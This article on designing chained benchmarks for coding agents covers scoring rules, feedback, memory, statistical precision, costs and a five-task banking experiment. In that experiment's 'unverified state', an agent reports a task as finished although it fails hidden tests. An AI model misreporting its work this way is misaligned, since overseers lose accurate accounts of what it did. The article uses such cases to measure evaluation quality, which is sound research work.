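Testing only the repository left at the end of a chain resembles big-bang integration. Running the hidden tests after every task is closer to the bottom-up method, because it shows which task introduced a failure. The top-down equivalent would start from the reference state and swap in the agent's patches one at a time. This is often impractical, since a patch the agent wrote on top of its own code may not fit the developers' code.

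### Where the chain comes from

Three benchmarks from 2026 show how much designs can differ.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents an old version of a real project and sets a later version as the target. The benchmark has 100 such pairs from 68 Python projects, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. One agent, the Architect, sees which of the target version's tests fail and writes up to five requirements in ordinary language. A second agent, the Programmer, implements them. This repeats for up to 20 rounds, usually with the same model in both roles.

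*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generates its tasks automatically. The agent builds a server that stores records and answers requests from other programs, then receives up to 100 rounds of changes. Each round combines five small changes, such as renaming a field. The benchmark keeps its own description of what the server should do and generates both the changes and the tests from it. The tests only send requests to the server, so the agent can organise its code in any way.

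*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 26 tasks written by engineers, each with 5 to 15 rounds, for 227 rounds in total. Every task includes at least one correction and one instruction that conflicts with an earlier one.

| Benchmark | After a failure | What the agent learns from the tests | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-CI | The failed work stays and the rounds continue | Requirements based on the failing tests | Progress towards the target, averaged over rounds |
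| StaminaBench | The agent may get retries, then the run ends | Nothing, pass or fail, test names, or full errors | Rounds passed |
| EvoCode-Bench | The run ends | Nothing | Share of rounds passed in the best of four attempts |
| BOBA-Bench | The failed work stays and the chain continues | Nothing | Share of chains complete at the end |

Each source of tasks has a different weakness. StaminaBench's generated tasks are certain to fit together, but they all concern one kind of program. Project histories may contain too few tasks that correct earlier work or conflict with it, whereas engineers can write such tasks themselves. In the early rounds of EvoCode-Bench, agents passed 43% of the rounds that extended earlier work, 32% of those that corrected it and 25% of those that conflicted with it. But the engineers' choices determine how often each kind of round occurs.

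Real histories are more natural, but the designer has to work out which tasks depend on which. *SWE-Milestone* starts from Git's record of which commit last changed each line, then uses an AI agent to look for less obvious links, such as one function calling another. Applying the commits in a new order reveals some of the remaining links, because a commit that needs a missing one won't apply. The number of dependent tasks varies greatly with the definition of dependence. In BOBA-Bench, 98% of later tasks depend on an earlier one if sharing a file is enough, but only 19% do if the task must import a whole module that an earlier task created. If most tasks in a chain are unrelated, the benchmark will show little harm from earlier mistakes, even when an agent is careless.

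### Stopping at the first failure

Shen and colleagues end a run at the first failure because they want to measure whether an agent can keep code working. If the agent carried on from broken code, a later failure could come from poor maintenance, poor repair or a hard new instruction. They also test each round on its own, starting from the reference state.

Twelve of the 13 agents scored 22 to 40 points higher from the reference state than in the chain. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, scored 76.7% from the reference state and 54.0% in the chain. Shen and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the state of the agent's own code. But when a run ends early, every later round scores zero, which would create a gap even if the agent's code did no harm.

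Suppose an agent passes each round 76.7% of the time, whatever code it starts from, and a task has nine rounds, about the average. With one attempt, it would score about 33%. With the best of four attempts, it would score about 69% if the attempts were independent, and close to 33% if it always failed the same rounds. The actual score of 54.0% lies between these two, so the whole gap could come from the scoring.

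The fall in scores over successive rounds has the same problem. Across all agents, the pass rate in the chain dropped from 26.9% at round 3 to 21.3% at round 5, while the rate from the reference state stayed between 52% and 57%. But that drop means that about 89% of the runs still going passed each next round. Those runs came from stronger agents on easier tasks, and each had up to four attempts, so the 89% doesn't show that an agent's own code is the better starting point. A fair comparison would rerun only the rounds an agent reached, starting from the reference state.

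Even that comparison could only show whether correct agent code is harder to build on. A benchmark that stops at the first failure can't measure how an undetected failure affects the next task, because it never runs that task.

*EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark for web applications, usefully treats stopping at the first failure and scoring every request independently as two ends of one adjustable scale. If the agent receives no feedback, an evaluator can run every chain to the end and calculate the stop-at-first-failure score afterwards. Stopping a run at the first failure leaves no results for the later requests.

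SWE-CI continues after a failure, but the next requirements depend on what is still failing, so an agent that breaks something may be told to repair it. This resembles work on a project with good tests, but two agents soon have different tasks and can't be compared on the same one. The result also depends on the Architect's skill, because the Programmer can only follow the requirements the Architect writes.

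### Memory and feedback

EvoCode-Bench keeps both the code and the conversation throughout a task, which resembles one programmer working with an agent all afternoon. BOBA-Bench keeps only the code, which resembles a team that opens a new session for each request. Neither approach is more correct in general.

Memory also changes the effect of feedback. When Cuadron and Gupta sent agents false alarms, the agents rarely broke correct code if they still had the conversation in which they wrote it. When each repair started in a fresh conversation, the agents broke something roughly 4% to 11% of the time, depending on the model and how often the false alarms came.

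StaminaBench tests the value of feedback directly. Without it, none of the seven models averaged much more than six rounds out of 100. Letting agents see the test results and retry improved performance by up to a factor of 12, with most of the gain coming in the first three to five attempts. These results are a good guide for someone who has thorough tests and can show them to the agent, but they are of little use for judging unattended work, which is closest to FeatureArc's fourth level of delegation.

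### What the scores can hide

Counting the rounds an agent survives makes a modest failure rate look dramatic. In StaminaBench, GLM-5 had the best average without feedback, at 6.2 rounds. An agent that had an 86% chance of passing each round would last about that long. Each round combines five changes, so that is about 97% per change if the changes are independent. Raising the rate per round from 86% to 98.6% would increase the expected run from about 6 rounds to about 70, so small improvements in reliability can greatly increase this score.

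SWE-CI compares the number of passing tests after each round with the number at the start:

```
if at least as many tests pass as at the start:
    progress = tests gained ÷ tests the target version gained

if fewer tests pass:
    progress = −(tests lost) ÷ tests passing at the start
```

Its main score, EvoScore, is a weighted average of progress over the rounds, with each round weighted γ times as much as the one before. Suppose one agent's progress over three rounds is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, while another's is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Both score 0.5 with γ = 1, but with γ = 2 the first scores 0.63 and the second 0.37.

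Chen and colleagues intend the extra weight to reward code that is easy to maintain. But a poor late score could also result from an undetected mistake or from the hardest requirements being left until last, and EvoScore doesn't separate these causes. It can also miss a regression, because an agent that fixes ten tests and breaks ten others makes no net progress but has damaged the program. SWE-CI therefore reports how often an agent finishes without any regression. Most of the 20 models did so in fewer than a quarter of cases, and only two Claude Opus models did so in more than half.

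A chained evaluation needs at least two scores. The first is the share of chains in which every task succeeds. Much of its fall as chains grow longer comes simply from multiplying the success rates of the individual tasks. The second is the success rate on each new task's own tests, reported separately for clean and broken starting code to show whether mistakes spread from one task to later ones.

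### How many independent observations a benchmark has

SWE-Milestone has 98 milestones from only seven projects. If an agent misunderstands one project, it may fail many of that project's milestones, so the 98 results are not independent.

Cuadron and Gupta compare the precision of several benchmarks. They give a 95% interval of ±29.8 percentage points for SWE-Milestone and ±5.8 for BOBA-Bench, which has 280 chains. These are the intervals for a 50% success rate if each chain counts as one observation. If SWE-Milestone's 98 milestones were independent, its interval would be about ±9.7.

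The truth is probably between ±9.7 and ±29.8. A standard formula estimates how many independent observations a set of related tasks is worth:

```
effective number = total tasks ÷ (1 + (tasks per chain − 1) × ρ)
```

Here ρ is the correlation between results in the same chain. It is 0 if the tasks are independent and 1 if they always pass or fail together. With 14 tasks per chain and ρ = 0.2, the 98 milestones give about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the interval is about ±18 points. None of these intervals fits SWE-Milestone's main score exactly, because it gives partial credit. The BOBA-Bench paper also warns in an appendix against reading such simple calculations too literally.

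The ±5.8 margin is also slightly too narrow, because the 280 chains come from 140 projects and some overlap. Allowing for chains from the same project gives GPT-6 Astra's first-attempt score of 51.1% an interval of 44.3% to 57.8%, or nearly ±7.

More attempts at the same chains are a poor substitute for more projects. Claude Opus 5.5's first attempts gave an interval 12.6 points wide, and averaging eight attempts narrowed it only to 10.6. The extra attempts reduce the effect of luck, but they don't measure how the agent would do on different code.

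Comparing two conditions on the same chains helps much more. Opus 5.5's chain completion rate was 7.1 points higher (interval 2.5 to 12.0) when it was told that its work had failed and could repair it than when it got no such message. With a different set of chains for each condition, the interval would have been about ±9 points and would have included zero. For this reason, Sobal and colleagues test every agent on the same 20 scenarios.

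### What a full run costs

One full run of *SWE-Milestone* costs about $500 with a model such as Claude Opus 4.5, or about $70 per project. At that price, 280 projects would cost about $20,000. BOBA-Bench's tasks are smaller. In Cuadron and Gupta's earlier runs, which kept one conversation throughout, a chain of 20 tasks cost an estimated $9 to $22 on average, depending on the model. One attempt at all 280 chains would cost roughly $2,500 to $6,200, and eight attempts would cost eight times as much. Running the hidden tests adds only about a tenth of a cent per check.

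Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many independent chains, so the budget soon limits how small a difference a benchmark can detect. For the same money, a designer will usually learn more from short chains in many projects than from long chains in a few. Long chains are the better choice when the question is about length itself, such as whether agent code becomes harder to extend after dozens of changes.

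### A design for one chain of five tasks

A small experiment can separate the effect of correct agent code from the effect of an undetected failure. Suppose the banking program already stores balances in cents, and the chain has these tasks:

1. Add an overdraft fee.
2. Print the fee on the monthly statement.
3. Let customers download the statement.
4. Let each customer set a limit for a low-balance warning.
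5. Print a warning on the statement when the balance is below the limit.

The experiment compares success on the fifth task from three starting states. The evaluator prepares and tests them as follows:

1. Apply the developers' patches for the first four tasks and check that all the tests pass. This is the reference state.
2. Have the agent do the first three tasks on its own code, retrying each one until its hidden tests pass and nothing earlier has broken. Save the result.
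3. Run the fourth task repeatedly from that saved code. Keep one attempt that passes all the hidden tests (the verified state) and one that the agent reports as finished although it fails (the unverified state).
4. Run the fifth task eight times from each of the three states. Use a fresh conversation each time, with the same instructions, limits and visible tests, and don't tell the agent which state it has.
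5. Score the new task's fail-to-pass tests, along with the existing tests that passed in that starting state. Report older failures separately, so that they don't count twice.

The verified and unverified states contain the same code for the first three tasks and differ only in the agent's attempt at the fourth. For example, the agent might save a $20 limit as 2000 cents in one attempt and as 20 in the other, which would fail a hidden test. On the fifth task, an agent that compares a balance of 1050 cents with the limit of 20 will print no warning for a customer who has $10.50.

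The table gives some invented results, averaged over many such chains.

| Reference | Verified | Unverified | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | Earlier work makes no difference, so a low chain score comes from multiplication |
| 90% | 90% | 65% | Undetected failures make the next task harder |
| 90% | 65% | 65% | The agent's correct code is harder to build on, or the tests favour the developers' version |
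| 65% | 65% | 65% | The fifth task is hard from any starting point |

If the third pattern appears, the evaluator should check the failed tests against the task descriptions before blaming the agent's code.

Real results will usually be mixed. For example, an agent's success rate might fall 4 points, from 90% to 86%, when it builds on its own correct code, and another 21 points, to 65%, when its own code contains an undetected failure.

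A single chain can't establish any of these patterns. With eight runs per state, success rates of 90% and 65% are about seven and five successes, and chance could easily produce that difference. Cuadron and Gupta used about 300 starting points in some 120 projects to measure the difference between the developers' code and verified agent code to within about 3 points. Their comparison of broken code with the developers' code used 120 to 256 starting points per model, with intervals of about ±7 to ±11 points.

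The design also leaves out tasks that the agent always passes or always fails, because it needs one passing and one failing attempt. If the agent fails 5% of the time, the evaluator will need about 20 attempts at the fourth task to get one failure. Adding one run of each of the first three tasks and 24 runs of the fifth makes at least 47 task runs per chain, or roughly $21 to $52 at BOBA-Bench's prices. Collecting failures from ordinary runs, as Cuadron and Gupta did, is cheaper, but the verified and unverified states then share less code.

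If an evaluator can use only two states, the verified and unverified ones are the better pair for measuring the harm of a mistake. The agent wrote the code in both, so a hidden bias toward the developers' version is less likely to distort the comparison.
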